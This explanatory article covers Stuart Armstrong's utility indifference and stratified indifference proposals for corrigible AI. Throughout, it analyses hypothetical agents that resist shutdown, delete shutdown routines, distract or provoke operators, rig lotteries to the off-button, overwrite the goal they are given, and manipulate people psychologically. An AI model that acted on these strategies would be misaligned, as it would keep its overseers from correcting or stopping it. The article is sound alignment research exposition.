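# Stratified indifference: Stuart Armstrong's proposal for an AI that gains nothing by manipulating which goal it is given

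## 2010 to mid-2016: utility indifference and how an agent could exploit it

Stratified indifference is a design for an artificial agent whose goal people will choose, or change, after the agent has started work. Stuart Armstrong, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, proposed it in 2016 so that the agent would gain nothing by steering the people who make the choice. The design belongs to a family of methods called utility indifference, which Armstrong started in 2010. Under some of the earlier methods, an agent could gain by tying the human choice to a lucky event, and Armstrong designed stratified indifference to fix this flaw.

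### Why an agent would interfere with its own goal

All these schemes assume an agent that maximises expected utility. A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome. For each available action, the agent multiplies each outcome's number by the probability that the action leads to it, then adds up the results to get the action's expected utility. It takes the action with the highest total. For example, an action that leads to an outcome worth 10 with probability 0.3, and otherwise to one worth 0, has an expected utility of 3.

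An agent that maximises a utility function has a reason to protect it, even if nobody programmed it to. Suppose an agent's utility function u counts paperclips, and its makers are considering replacing u with v, which assigns high utility to a safe shutdown. The agent can judge the replacement only by u, and the replacement scores very badly because an agent that maximises v makes hardly any paperclips. Telling the agent that its makers meant v all along doesn't change this. Adding a shutdown routine doesn't help either. According to Arbital's *Utility indifference*, a mid-2016 survey of the problem, an agent that can edit its own code will delete the routine so that it can keep making paperclips.

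Corrigibility is the opposite disposition. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong, 2015) lists four requirements for a corrigible agent. It must tolerate, and preferably assist, its makers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive them. It should tend to repair broken safety measures, or at least report the damage. When it modifies itself or builds other agents, it must preserve its makers' ability to correct it.

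Soares and colleagues then study a simpler case with a single shutdown button. They look for a utility function that makes the agent shut down when someone presses the button, but gives it no incentive to prevent or cause the press. The function must also make the agent build only successors that obey the button, and otherwise leave it pursuing u. Removing the incentive matters because they would rather have an agent that never searches for ways to mislead its makers. If the makers only added a penalty for deception, the agent would still have reason to search for ways that the penalty's definition doesn't cover.

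Both goals could be written into one function, so that u counts if nobody presses the button and v counts if somebody does, but the agent's behaviour would then depend on how v is scaled relative to u. Suppose the agent expects 10 from u if nobody presses, shutting down on command is worth c under v, and there is an even chance of a press. By giving up 1 unit of u, the agent can distract its operators and cut that chance to 10 per cent. Leaving them alone has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5c, and distracting them has an expected utility of 0.9 × 9 + 0.1c, so the agent does better by distracting them whenever c is below 7.75. If giving up the same 1 unit would instead raise the chance of a press to 90 per cent, the agent does better by provoking the operators whenever c is above 10.25, and it might do real harm just to get itself shut down.

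Between 7.75 and 10.25, the agent doesn't benefit from either kind of meddling. But this safe range shrinks towards the single value 10 as manipulation gets easier, and that value can change too. For example, an agent that receives money expects more from u than it did before, which gives it a motive to prevent the button from being pressed. Soares and colleagues prove the general form of both failures. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves theorems suggesting that agents which meet some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause the press, even when they have to sacrifice something they value to do so.

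An agent that learns its goal from people, rather than being corrected with a button, has the same incentive. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) notes that such an agent could question people when they are tired, phrase its questions to get a particular answer, or bribe or threaten the respondent. His example is an agent that gives equal weight to two candidate goals, baking cakes and causing deaths, and that can produce either one cake or three deaths. It foresees that if it asks which goal is right, the answer will be cake, and it will then bake one cake for a utility of 1. If it never asks, it stays undecided and causes three deaths, which at half weight are worth 1.5, so it doesn't ask. Stratified indifference later addressed this problem, in which an agent manages the choice between its possible goals because one of them is easier to satisfy.

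### Armstrong's scheme of 2010

Armstrong began with an observer holding a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the first sign of defection. An AI that wants to defect would first stop the observer from using the detonator. In a 2010 post, *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, he supposes that defecting without touching the observer fails 1 per cent of the time for ordinary reasons, while defecting and also taking control of the observer fails 2 per cent of the time because the plan is more complicated. If the AI valued an explosion as much as a successful takeover, the simpler plan would score higher, at 0.99 against 0.98. The AI would then leave the observer alone, and the observer could still blow it up.

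Setting those two utilities equal by hand is hopeless, because nobody can list all the worlds that count as a takeover. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) avoids this problem by making the detonation depend on a random event X, preferably a quantum measurement. The explosives go off if X = 1, which has probability p, and don't if X = 0, which has probability 1 − p. Armstrong then corrects the utility function as follows.

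1. Sort the possible worlds in which X takes place into classes, so that each class E holds the worlds with the same history up to X.
2. Split each class into E₁, the worlds where X = 1, and E₀, the worlds where X = 0.
3. Work out U(E₁) and U(E₀), the average utility of each half as measured by u.
4. Leave the utilities in E₀ as they are, and likewise those of worlds where X never takes place. Give every world ω in E₁ the new utility u*(ω) = u(ω) − U(E₁) + U(E₀).

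(Armstrong writes v for the corrected function; the star avoids a clash with the second goal v.) If the worlds in E₁ average 2 and those in E₀ average 50, every world in E₁ gains 48, and both sets now average 50. The class is worth p × 50 + (1 − p) × 50, which is 50 whatever p is. The agent therefore gains nothing by raising or lowering p, and its makers can set p as close to 1 as they like. They must be able to apply the correction, but they don't need to understand u.

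Sorting worlds into classes by shared history helps keep the agent indifferent as it gathers evidence before X. Armstrong first applied a single correction to all the X = 1 worlds, and Nick Bostrom found a flaw. For example, an agent might consider four worlds equally likely. The two with X = 0 are worth 2 and 0, and the two with X = 1 are both worth 0. The X = 0 worlds average 1, so the single correction raises both X = 1 worlds to 1. If the agent then learns something that rules out the X = 0 world worth 0 and one of the X = 1 worlds, the remaining worlds are worth 2 if X = 0 and 1 if X = 1, and the agent is no longer indifferent. Correcting each class separately prevents this. Nothing the agent observes before X can distinguish two worlds with the same history up to X, so evidence either removes a whole class or leaves it intact.

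A quantum measurement is a good choice for X because the probabilities of its outcomes are fixed and the agent cannot learn the result in advance. If the agent learned beforehand that X = 0 was impossible, U(E₀) would be an average over worlds of zero probability, and calculating it would mean dividing zero by zero.

A commenter on the 2010 post worked out that an agent with this utility function acts as if it were certain that X will come out as 0. Armstrong agreed, but he preferred to get that behaviour by changing the utility function rather than by planting the false belief directly. A very capable agent with a planted belief would be reasoning from a falsehood, and it might notice. The commenter also doubted that the explosives would help much, because the observer could still telephone somebody or press some other button. The AI would therefore keep looking cooperative until it could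 survive everything else people might try. Armstrong replied that indifference might at least buy time and that it had other uses.

The lottery trick, which is central to what follows, came up in the same discussion. A commenter imagined buying a ticket with a 1 per cent chance of winning and arranging to die if it lost. The ticket won in nearly all the worlds where the buyer survives, so if death counts as much as survival, the plan looks like a certain win. Armstrong answered that his scheme compares only worlds that share the same history up to X, and the lottery is over by then. The correction therefore sets a world where the ticket lost and the explosives went off equal to one where the ticket lost and the explosives failed, not to one where the ticket won. The commenter accepted this.

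### The 2015 version and the lottery ticket

Soares and colleagues analysed a simpler variant, and it lacks that protection. In their model the agent takes an action a, then observes whether the shutdown command has come, then acts again. There is no random event between the command and its effect. The combined utility is

- u, if no command comes;
- v + f(a), if the command comes, where f(a) = E[u | no command; a] − E[v | command; a].

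E[u | no command; a] is the average of u over the worlds where the agent has taken action a and no command has come. The term f(a) is a compensatory reward, equal to what the agent would have expected from u without the command minus what it expects from v with it. Since f(a) is fixed by the time the agent chooses its second action, it doesn't affect that choice, and an agent that has received the command behaves exactly as a v-maximiser would.

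Before the command the picture is stranger. Write P for the probability of the command given a. The expected value of a is then

(1 − P) × E[u | no command; a] + P × (E[v | command; a] + E[u | no command; a] − E[v | command; a]).

The two v terms cancel and P drops out, leaving E[u | no command; a]. The agent therefore picks its first action by considering only worlds in which the command never comes. In one sense this achieves the scheme's aim, because the agent won't give up any u merely to change the probability of a press.

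The agent also won't give up anything to keep the button working. Soares and colleagues imagine it writing software for heavy construction machinery. If software that halts on command takes slightly more effort to write, the agent writes software that doesn't, however badly machinery that keeps running after a shutdown scores under v. The compensatory reward cancels any loss under v. They write that Armstrong's version avoids this failure. Armstrong was more cautious in the same year, listing the agent's lack of interest in preserving its updating machinery as an issue that a small tweak might resolve.

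Worse, the agent can change which worlds lack a command. In the paper's example, a coin toss is worth 10 under u for heads and 0 for tails, so watching the coin is worth 5. If the agent builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only in worlds with heads, and the plan scores 10.

Benja Fallenstein, the paper's second author, also worked through the lottery form of the argument, in which the distortion can be arbitrarily large. Suppose u counts money and the agent has 10. A ticket costs 1 and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of paying 1,000. For another 1, the agent can build a device that presses the shutdown button unless the ticket wins. People might also press the button for reasons unrelated to the lottery.

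| Plan | Money the plan yields on average | Value the agent assigns to it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Buy the ticket | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| Buy the ticket and build the device | 8.1 | 1,008 |

With the device in place, the absence of a command implies that the ticket won, so the agent values the plan as if the jackpot were certain. In the 9,999 cases out of 10,000 where the ticket loses, the device presses the button and the agent shuts down with 8. The compensatory reward makes up the difference only in the agent's utility calculation. Yudkowsky nicknamed this trick an "infinite improbability drive"; a plainer name is lottery manipulation.

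This behavior can be dangerous in cases beyond tickets and robot arms. An agent that cannot reach its own button could commit itself to doing something destructive whenever events disappoint it, so that its operators press the button for it. Conversely, if the operators tend to shut the agent down after what it regards as very good news, it gains by changing that tendency.

An agent can also exploit a scheme that has no compensatory reward. Arbital describes one that averages u over the worlds where the button is not pressed and v over the worlds where it is, then gives them fixed weights of 0.75 and 0.25. Suppose an asteroid will hit the Earth with 99 per cent probability. The agent arranges for the button to be pressed if and only if the asteroid strikes, and from then on it acts as if the chance of a strike were 25 per cent. Both schemes use an evidential counterfactual, meaning that they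 evaluate a goal by conditioning on that goal having been chosen, so the agent benefits from any correlation it creates between the choice and good luck. Soares and colleagues noted the resemblance to evidential decision theory, which the philosopher David Lewis had criticised for recommending that people manage the news, and suggested that some kind of counterfactual reasoning might fix the problem.

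### Rare events and bad bets

A causal counterfactual evaluates a goal as if something the agent can't influence had set the choice. The agent then gains nothing by correlating the button with a lottery, because the lottery doesn't affect the button in the imagined case. Armstrong's rare random event is one way to build this into a utility function. When the agent's goal is to be changed, the command goes through a process that almost always lets it pass but has a tiny chance of blocking it permanently. An agent that switches from u to v receives v − E[v | the switch happens] + E[u | the command is blocked].

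Fallenstein checked whether this version escapes the lottery manipulation. If no command comes, the agent reasons with the true probabilities. If a command comes, it values the situation as though the command had been blocked and it were still pursuing u. An agent that buys the ticket and wins has 1,008. If it loses, the device presses the button, and the agent values the outcome at 8, the amount it would hold if it had lost the lottery and the signal had been blocked. The average is 8.1, the ticket's true expected value, so the agent keeps its original 10 and doesn't buy the ticket. Fallenstein found no way to rebuild the trick but did not prove that none exists. The result also requires the random event that determines whether the command is blocked to be independent of everything the agent does, because an agent that could influence that event could manipulate the lottery again.

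The drawback is that the agent acts on wildly wrong odds. After the button is pressed, the signal fails in, say, one case in 10¹⁰⁰, and the agent gives weight only to that case. Fallenstein illustrates this with a bet between the agent and a businessperson. The agent makes sure that someone presses the button. If the signal gets through, the agent hands over all it owns; if the signal fails, the businessperson hands over ten times as much. Anybody with ordinary beliefs would take the businessperson's side, but the agent gladly takes the other and almost certainly loses everything.

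Another researcher, Jessica Taylor, ran into much the same difficulty in 2016 with a more symmetrical design. A hidden die roll, made before the button comes into play, determines how the button behaves. With a tiny probability it jams so that nobody can press it, with the same tiny probability it presses itself, and otherwise it works normally. The agent's utility counts u only in worlds where the button jams and v only in worlds where it presses itself, and ignores all other worlds. In the worlds that count, physical force on the button has no effect, so the agent has no reason to push it or guard it. Before the choice, the agent gathers resources and puts off important decisions. It then pursues whichever goal the button's state indicates.

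Taylor found two problems with this. One is that the agent again makes bad bets. In the worlds it cares about, the state of the button is independent of whether a human wanted to press it, so the agent will bet money that the button will stay up even while someone is pushing it with full force.

The other problem, which Taylor credits to Yudkowsky, seems to me more serious for anyone living alongside the agent. In some of the worlds where the button jams, people have tried to press it and failed. They would then try to stop the agent by other means (Taylor suggests bombs), which is bad for u. The agent therefore has a motive to make sure in advance that people won't resist after a failed press, for instance by manipulating them psychologically. One could tell people not to use bombs when the button jams, but Taylor thought that brittle and unrealistic. She traced both problems to the agent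 ignoring worlds that hold nearly all the actual probability, and was quite unsure whether any form of indifference could do without a causal counterfactual of this kind.

Armstrong opens his first post on the new idea, *Corrigibility through stratified indifference*, with the same complaint about failed attempts. An agent built on the rare event is indifferent between a world where people change its goal and a world where they try to and fail, and the second world is peculiar, full of people panicking and trying again. He wanted the agent to be indifferent between worlds where people choose u and worlds where they choose v. Conditioning on the choice is the direct way to compare those worlds, but it makes the lottery manipulation possible again. Armstrong labelled this the "causal" counterfactual, then dropped the label after Taylor pointed out, in the comments on a follow-up, *Corrigibility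 through stratified indifference and learning*, that the evidential version is the one with the problem. In mid-2016, then, both available versions were flawed. An agent built on the evidential version would buy lottery tickets and shut itself down when they lost, and one built on the causal version would act as if the world it almost certainly inhabits did not exist.

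## 2016: the first version, which sorts outcomes by their utility values

Armstrong published the first version of stratified indifference on 19 August 2016. He introduces the idea with a lottery of his own. Fallenstein's agent began with the goal u and might later have to switch to v, whereas Armstrong's agent has not yet been told which of the two to maximise and aims to score well on whichever one it gets.

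### A lottery with two candidate goals

Humans will later choose u or v with even odds, though the agent could force either choice. The agent also holds a lottery ticket that wins with probability 0.1. If the ticket wins, the agent can wait for the humans to choose and then spend the money on raising the chosen utility to 1. If the ticket loses, u ends up at 0 and v at 0.5, whatever the humans choose.

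If the agent leaves the humans alone, it expects 0.1 when they choose u and 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55 when they choose v. Doing nothing is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.325, of which v contributes 0.275. Armstrong's post gives 0.525 for v, which is the average of v over all worlds, including those where the humans chose u and the agent spent its winnings on u. The figure of 0.275 comes from a commenter on *Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning*, where Armstrong reused the lottery. The slip doesn't affect the argument, because forcing v is worth 0.55, more than the 0.325 from doing nothing, so an agent without any correction forces v.

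The obvious correction is the compensatory reward, which the agent would receive when the humans choose v. Armstrong disliked its asymmetry, since it uses u alone as the standard. A more even-handed rule would move the values of both goals to their average, weighted by how likely the humans are to choose each one. But if the weights are set just before the humans announce their choice, one weight is already close to 1, so the average nearly equals the value of the goal they are about to choose and there is hardly anything left to compensate. An agent that had spent the previous week pushing the humans towards v would keep almost everything it had gained.

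Armstrong therefore considered making the adjustment at every action. The AI would value each action as if the humans were as likely to choose u as they would be under some default action ∅, such as doing nothing.

The agent can defeat both the one-sided rule and the adjustment at every action by arranging for the humans to choose u if the ticket wins and v if it loses. Then u equals 1 in every world where they choose u. The one-sided rule raises the value of the v worlds to match, so the plan scores 1. Under the adjustment at every action, the plan scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Doing nothing scores 0.1 under the first rule and 0.325 under the second, so the agent carries out the plan under both.

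In a later catalogue, *All the indifference designs*, Armstrong describes the flaw in general terms, saying that the agent will make a goal less likely if that makes the goal much more rewarding when it is assigned, because the scheme doesn't account for the drop in probability.

### Two flows in opposite directions

Armstrong starts his diagnosis with what happens to each of four groups of worlds when the agent switches from doing nothing to carrying out the manipulation.

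| Ticket | Probability | Choice under ∅ | Final (u, v) under ∅ | Choice under the manipulation | Final (u, v) under the manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins | 0.05 | u | (1, 0.5) | u | (1, 0.5) |
| Wins | 0.05 | v | (0, 1) | u | (1, 0.5) |
| Loses | 0.45 | u | (0, 0.5) | v | (0, 0.5) |
| Loses | 0.45 | v | (0, 0.5) | v | (0, 0.5) |

In the second row, 0.05 of probability moves from v to u, and in the third, 0.45 moves from u to v. The net shift of 0.4 from u to v lowers the chance of the humans choosing u from 0.5 to 0.1.

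The rule that scored the plan at 0.75 corrects only the net flow. In effect, it moves 0.4 of probability back to u and values it at 1, the average of u over the worlds where the humans now choose u. But the worlds that left u all had losing tickets, where u is 0, so the rule values them as if they had winning tickets.

Armstrong points out that the final situation is not itself a problem. After the manipulation, the humans choose u with probability 0.1, u is 1 when they choose u, and v is 0.5 when they choose v. Another action could lead to the same three numbers by setting u to 1 and v to 0.5 in every world, while a separate process lowers the probability that they choose u to 0.1. The rise in u would then be a real gain, and the agent's makers would want the agent to be indifferent to the change in probability, so 0.75 would be the right score.

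Any rule that uses only those three numbers must give both actions the same score, so it will score one of them incorrectly. The correction has to track and undo each flow separately.

### Strata and the formula

Armstrong first considered conditioning on events such as the lottery result. That would work here, but he couldn't see a general way to choose the events. He instead conditioned on the utility values themselves, assuming that u and v can each take only a discrete set of values. The calculation for an action a goes as follows.

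1. Sort the possible worlds by the final values that u and v would have under ∅. All the worlds with u = α and v = β form one stratum, and P(α,β | ∅) is its probability.
2. For each stratum, find p_αβ, the probability that the humans choose u, given ∅ and those final values.
3. Belonging to a stratum implies certain background facts about the world, including how various random events turn out. Keep those facts, replace ∅ with a, and work out the probability P_αβ;a(α′,β′) that u and v now end up at α′ and β′. This is the probability that flows from (α,β) to (α′,β′).
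4. Value each new pair with the old weights, as p_αβ·α′ + (1 − p_αβ)·β′, and add everything up.

In one line:

E′(a) = Σ_(α,β) P(α,β | ∅) · Σ_(α′,β′) [p_αβ·α′ + (1 − p_αβ)·β′] · P_αβ;a(α′,β′)

(Armstrong's post prints a minus sign in place of the plus. Taken literally, that would reward the agent for driving v down. His own arithmetic uses a plus.)

The formula doesn't include the probability that the humans choose u under a, so the agent can't gain by shifting it. Shifting it still affects α′ and β′, because the humans' choice determines which goal the agent goes on to pursue.

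The lottery has three strata. The largest, (0, 0.5), contains every world with a losing ticket and has probability 0.9. Its p is 0.5 because the humans are equally likely to choose either goal there. The stratum (1, 0.5) has probability 0.05 and p = 1, since u reaches 1 only if the ticket wins and the humans choose u. The stratum (0, 1) also has probability 0.05, with p = 0. Armstrong scored two options, doing nothing and the manipulation. The formula can score the cruder options of forcing v and forcing u just as easily.

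| Action | From (0, 0.5) | From (1, 0.5) | From (0, 1) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.225 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.325 |
| Make the humans choose u only if the ticket wins | 0.225 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.3 |
| Force v | 0.225 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.275 |
| Force u | 0.225 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.3 |

A losing ticket leaves u at 0 and v at 0.5 whatever anyone chooses, so the first column never changes and all the differences come from winning tickets. Under the manipulation, the worlds in (0, 1), where the humans would have chosen v, move to (1, 0.5) because the agent now has u as its goal and spends the money on that. The formula still scores those worlds by v, which has dropped from 1 to 0.5, so the plan loses 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025. Forcing v does more damage because it makes the agent spend its winnings on v in worlds where the humans would have chosen u, and there u falls from 1 to 0.

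So the agent does nothing, as Armstrong wanted. It isn't strictly indifferent, since every kind of meddling in the table slightly lowers its score, but the formula doesn't forbid anything. If somebody offered to raise both u and v by 0.03 in every world on condition that the agent forced u, that plan would score 0.33 and the agent would accept. The scheme removes the gain from changing the humans' choice, but a gain from elsewhere can still outweigh the loss from meddling.

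Armstrong then applies the formula to an action that reaches the same final situation by really raising u. The default outcome is a single stratum with u = 0.1, v = 0.55 and even odds on the choice. The action changes these values directly to u = 1 and v = 0.5, and also cuts the chance of u to 0.1. All the probability moves from the first pair of values to the second, and the score, which still uses the default odds, is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. This beats the default's 0.325, so the agent takes the action. In the manipulation, u was 1 only in the worlds where the humans chose it, while here it is 1 even where they choose v. The formula therefore gives 0.75 here and 0.3 for the manipulation, although the three final numbers are the same.

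### Where does the probability flow?

Step 3 uses a counterfactual, because it keeps the background facts and changes the action. Someone has to decide which facts count as background. Armstrong, however, wrote that the method needs no counterfactuals, because the old probability of u and the new values of u and v are available.

He ran into this himself within three days. In *The non indifferent behaviour of stratified indifference*, dated 22 August 2016, he considers two events, A and A′, each with probability 1/2. The humans choose u if A happens and v if it doesn't. If A′ happens, u is 0 and v is 1; otherwise, u is 1 and v is 0. The agent can't change how likely either event is, but it can change how they are correlated. Under ∅, they always occur together, so the humans always pick the goal worth 0. Under action a, exactly one of them occurs, so the humans always pick the goal worth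 1.

The definition doesn't specify where the probability goes. Armstrong assumes that A comes first and that a only alters A′ afterwards. The humans' choice then stays the same but the two utilities swap values, so the stratum (0, 1), where the humans choose u, flows to (1, 0), and the stratum (1, 0), where they choose v, flows to (0, 1). Both score 1, so action a is worth 1, against 0 for doing nothing.

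If instead A′ comes first and a alters A, the utilities stay the same and the agent has changed the humans' choice to fit them. Each stratum flows to itself, so a is worth 0, the same as doing nothing. Both answers are sensible, since the agent tampers with the humans' choice in this case and serves it in the earlier one. But knowing how often each combination of A and A′ occurs under each action isn't enough to tell the two cases apart. The formula also needs information about what causes what, which the first version has no way to include.

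Armstrong thought the action worth 1 was reasonable, much like waiting until it is clear what the humans will choose and then maximising that. His own worry was that it didn't seem to fit within indifference, and he wrote that the scheme apparently failed to do what he had intended, at least in some situations.

### Worlds that share a stratum

A more serious weakness, judging by what it lets the agent do, is that the formula sorts worlds only by their utility values. Two worlds can have the same values of u and v under ∅ even though the humans would choose u in one and v in the other. The formula gives both worlds the same weight p, so it can't distinguish them.

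For example, suppose u counts apples and v counts pears. The neighbours grow either apples or pears, with equal probability, and the agent's owner will ask for the other fruit. If the agent does nothing, nothing grows, so every world falls into the stratum (0, 0) with p = 0.5. The agent could instead take a cutting from the neighbours' tree and grow one fruit from it. The fruit would be a pear whenever the owner would have asked for apples and an apple whenever the owner would have asked for pears, so the plan is always worth 0 by the goal the owner would have chosen. But the formula gives the plan a score of 0.5, because (0, 1) and (1, 0) are equally likely and it assigns each a value of 0.5.

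Growing the kind of fruit that the neighbours don't have would be worth 1 by the owner's goal, but it also scores 0.5. If the right tree were slightly harder to get, the agent would plant the wrong one. It also wouldn't give up any utility to find out which fruit the owner wants.

Let c be 1 in worlds where the humans would have chosen u and 0 in the others. The correct value of a stratum is the average of c·α′ + (1 − c)·β′. The formula's error is that it replaces c with its average, p, before multiplying. This gives the correct value only if c is uncorrelated with α′ − β′ inside the stratum, and in the orchard example the correlation is as strong as it can be.

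The score is also too sensitive to tiny differences in default values. If the worlds where the owner would ask for pears had a default value of 0.001 for v instead of 0, they would form their own stratum. Each stratum would then have a p of exactly 0 or 1, and the score of the wrong tree would fall from 0.5 to 0.

It is hard to say how often this would cause trouble. Armstrong expected that p might quite often be 0 or 1, because some pairs of values can be reached only by an agent that has worked on one goal alone since the humans chose it. Such strata contain no mixture, so they cause no error. In his own lottery, however, nine tenths of the probability is in a stratum with p = 0.5, and the formula avoids an error there only because none of the actions changes anything once the ticket has lost.

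Armstrong originally planned to sort the worlds further, by whether the humans would choose u or v, which would make p equal to 0 or 1 in every stratum. He dropped this step because it seemed unnecessary. With the step included, the wrong tree scores 0 and the right one scores 1. His second version sorts only by the humans' choice.

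## August 2016: the second version, based on what humans would have chosen

Armstrong had a second version by 30 August 2016, eleven days after publishing the first. It ignores the final utility values and sorts worlds into only two strata, according to whether the humans would have chosen u or v if the agent had taken the default action. He gave the formal definition in *Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning* and a plainer account in *Simplified explanation of stratification*. LessWrong dates the formal post to May 2017, but Armstrong answered Taylor's questions about it on 30 August 2016 and linked to the plainer account in his answer.

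### A goal written on paper

In the plainer account, people have written the agent's true goal, u or v, on a piece of paper. The agent will read the paper in an hour and adopt whichever goal it names. Its utility function is

W = I_u·u + I_v·v,

where I_u is 1 if the paper names u in an hour's time and 0 otherwise, and I_v = 1 − I_u. It makes no difference to W how the words got there, so nothing stops the agent from altering the paper or swapping it for another.

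Armstrong draws the situation as a causal graph. Each node stands for some fact about the world, and an arrow runs from one node to another if the first directly influences the second. A node's descendants are all the nodes that can be reached from it by following arrows. This graph has four nodes:

- W₀, the goal on the paper now;
- Act, the agent's action;
- W₁, the goal on the paper in an hour;
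- W₌, the goal the agent ends up with.

Arrows run from W₀ and Act to W₁, and from W₁ to W₌. If the agent takes the default action ∅ (doing nothing), W₀ alone determines W₁. If it overwrites the paper, its action alone determines W₁, regardless of what people originally wrote.

Suppose the agent thinks the paper names u with probability 0.6. Working only for u would produce 2 units of u and none of v, while working only for v would produce 10 units of v and none of u. Waiting and then following the paper has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.2, while writing v on the paper and pursuing v yields 10. Armstrong expects an agent that maximises W to usually overwrite the paper.

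### Scoring an action by the goal humans would have chosen

Armstrong wants the agent to maximise u if the humans would have chosen u without its intervention, and v if they would have chosen v. The agent scores an action a as follows.

1. Suppose that it takes ∅ and that the humans choose u. Work out how likely this makes every other fact in the graph.
2. Keep those probabilities for all the nodes that aren't descendants of Act, and discard the rest. Call the result P_∅,u.
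3. Replace ∅ with a, work out what happens to the descendants of Act, and find the expected value of u. Call this E_∅,u(u | a).
4. Do the same for v, to get E_∅,v(v | a).
5. Weight the two results by how likely the humans are to choose u or v under ∅, and add them up.

The full formula is

E_s(a) = P(I_u = 1 | ∅) · E_∅,u(u | a) + P(I_v = 1 | ∅) · E_∅,v(v | a)

Taylor was puzzled by steps 2 and 3, and asked how the agent could leave out everything the action affects and then take an average of u, since the action surely affects how much u the world ends up with. Armstrong replied that the agent leaves those facts out only until it puts in the real action, then recalculates them. It can also estimate u in worlds where the humans don't choose u, much as one can count apples in a world where nobody wants any. Keeping whatever the action doesn't influence is standard practice. Gallow's *Causal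 counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking* (2022) describes causal counterfactuals in general as holding fixed the factors that the supposed change doesn't causally influence.

In the paper example, W₀ isn't a descendant of Act, so in the u stratum it stays at u whatever the agent does. W₁ is a descendant, so the agent recomputes it for each action. If the agent writes v on the paper, W₁ becomes v, but the formula still scores that stratum by u.

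| Plan | Score for an agent that maximises W | Score under the second version |
|---|---|---|
| Read the paper and pursue the goal it names | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Write v and pursue v | 10 | 4 |
| Write u and pursue u | 2 | 1.2 |

Writing v now scores only 0.4 × 10 = 4, because in the other 60 per cent of cases the agent pursues v although people would have chosen a different goal.

The agent still has a reason to read the paper. Without reading it, the best it can do is pursue v and score 4, so reading is worth up to 1.2. Armstrong wanted an agent that cares about learning its goal but not about steering it, and earlier designs did only one or the other. *Learning values versus indifference* compares them by plotting the agent's expected utility against p, its probability that the goal is u. With the numbers above, an ordinary value learner that is about to be told its goal expects 2p + 10(1 −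 p). This falls as p rises, so the agent gains by lowering p. If nobody tells it, it can expect only the larger of 2p and 10(1 − p), and the gap between the two amounts is its incentive to learn. An agent with compensatory rewards has a flat line on the same graph. It gains nothing by changing p or by learning. Armstrong tried to use a compensatory reward to level the two ends of the value learner's line while keeping the gap, but couldn't get it to work. The second version keeps the gap and instead fixes p at its value under ∅.

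The lottery manipulation fails as before, scoring 0.3 against 0.325 for doing nothing. Under ∅, the ticket is independent of the humans' choice, so it wins with probability 0.1 in both strata. Tying the choice to the ticket afterwards doesn't change these probabilities.

The arrows in the graph also settle the case of events A and A′, because they show whether the agent's action changes the humans' choice or the values of the two utilities.

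### Why the probabilities in a graph aren't enough

Arrows and probabilities together still don't always give a single answer. Armstrong noticed this while working on the definition, and on 30 August he posted the problem as *Causal graphs and counterfactuals*. His example has two variables, A and B, each either 0 or 1, with an arrow from A to B. B matches A 75 per cent of the time. A can stand for the agent's action, with 0 meaning ∅, and B for the humans' choice. If B would be 0 when A is 0, what would B be if A were 1?

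Suppose A = 0 leads to B = 0. Whether B would be 1 if A were 1 depends on how B works. If B copies A with probability 0.75 and reverses it with probability 0.25, then B must be copying A in these worlds, so it would certainly be 1 if A were 1. But B might instead copy A with probability 0.5, stay at 0 regardless of A with probability 0.25, and stay at 1 regardless with probability 0.25. B would still match A 75 per cent of the time, but it would be copying A in only two thirds of the worlds where A = 0 leads to B = 0. In the other third, B would still be 0 if A were 1.

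The difference matters because the agent then pursues the goal the humans actually choose. To score an action, it needs to know how often the people who would have chosen u under ∅ will still choose u after the action.

A commenter pointed Armstrong to the standard solution, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It makes every variable in the graph a fixed function of its inputs and moves all the randomness into outside variables. Here, an outside variable would determine whether B copies A, reverses it or ignores it. Armstrong replied that he had already been doing this without theoretical justification, and he wrote the assumption into the plainer account.

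Once the functions are specified, the counterfactual has one answer. But as the commenter noted, observing how often A and B occur together can't in general show which functions are right, so an agent with excellent statistics on human behaviour could still have the wrong strata. The functions also require that the same inputs always produce the same result. Beckers (2024), in *Nondeterministic Causal Models*, calls this assumption unrealistic and develops models without it. If he is right, there may be no single fact about what a person would have chosen under ∅, and Armstrong's definition of the strata would need more work.

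### When humans change their minds

People may write u on the paper and later decide they want v. Armstrong adds a node for this change of mind, and the agent's response depends on whether that node is a descendant of Act.

Suppose the paper's owner writes u, then changes it to v after reading a book over lunch. She would have done this even if the agent had been idle (∅), so the agent treats v as the goal. Now suppose she changes it to v because she saw the agent cutting down her orchard. Under ∅ she would have left the paper alone, so the agent still scores its actions by u.

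Armstrong finds that it doesn't help to split the second kind of change into the owner's underlying character, which the agent hasn't affected, and her reaction to what she saw. The agent can use her character only to work out what she would have chosen under ∅, so her objection to the felling doesn't count as a correction.

This rule treats good and bad influence alike. If an agent shows the owner something true and important about v and she changes her mind for excellent reasons, the formula disregards that change just as it would if the agent had tricked her. Armstrong thought it might be fundamentally hard to tell whether an AI has taught people or manipulated them, and that the causal graph alone probably wouldn't be enough to do it.

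A commenter on *Simplified explanation of stratification* thought a simpler test might work. Suppose that, without interference, people's beliefs about the right goal would settle over time on some u*. An action would then help them learn if it made them more confident in u* at a given moment than ∅ would have. This covers an agent that speeds up a conclusion people were going to reach anyway. After talking to Armstrong, the commenter realised that Armstrong meant an agent that changes people's eventual beliefs for the better. The test can't count that as learning, since it defines u* by what would happen without the agent. The commenter wasn't sure that such a change was desirable.

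In a later post, *Simplified preferences needed*, Armstrong went further. He wrote that in his experience no abstract definition could separate safe policies from dangerous ones, and that there is no such thing as a generally corrigible agent. If he is right, the difficulty isn't limited to stratification, and any fix would have to include some information about what humans value.

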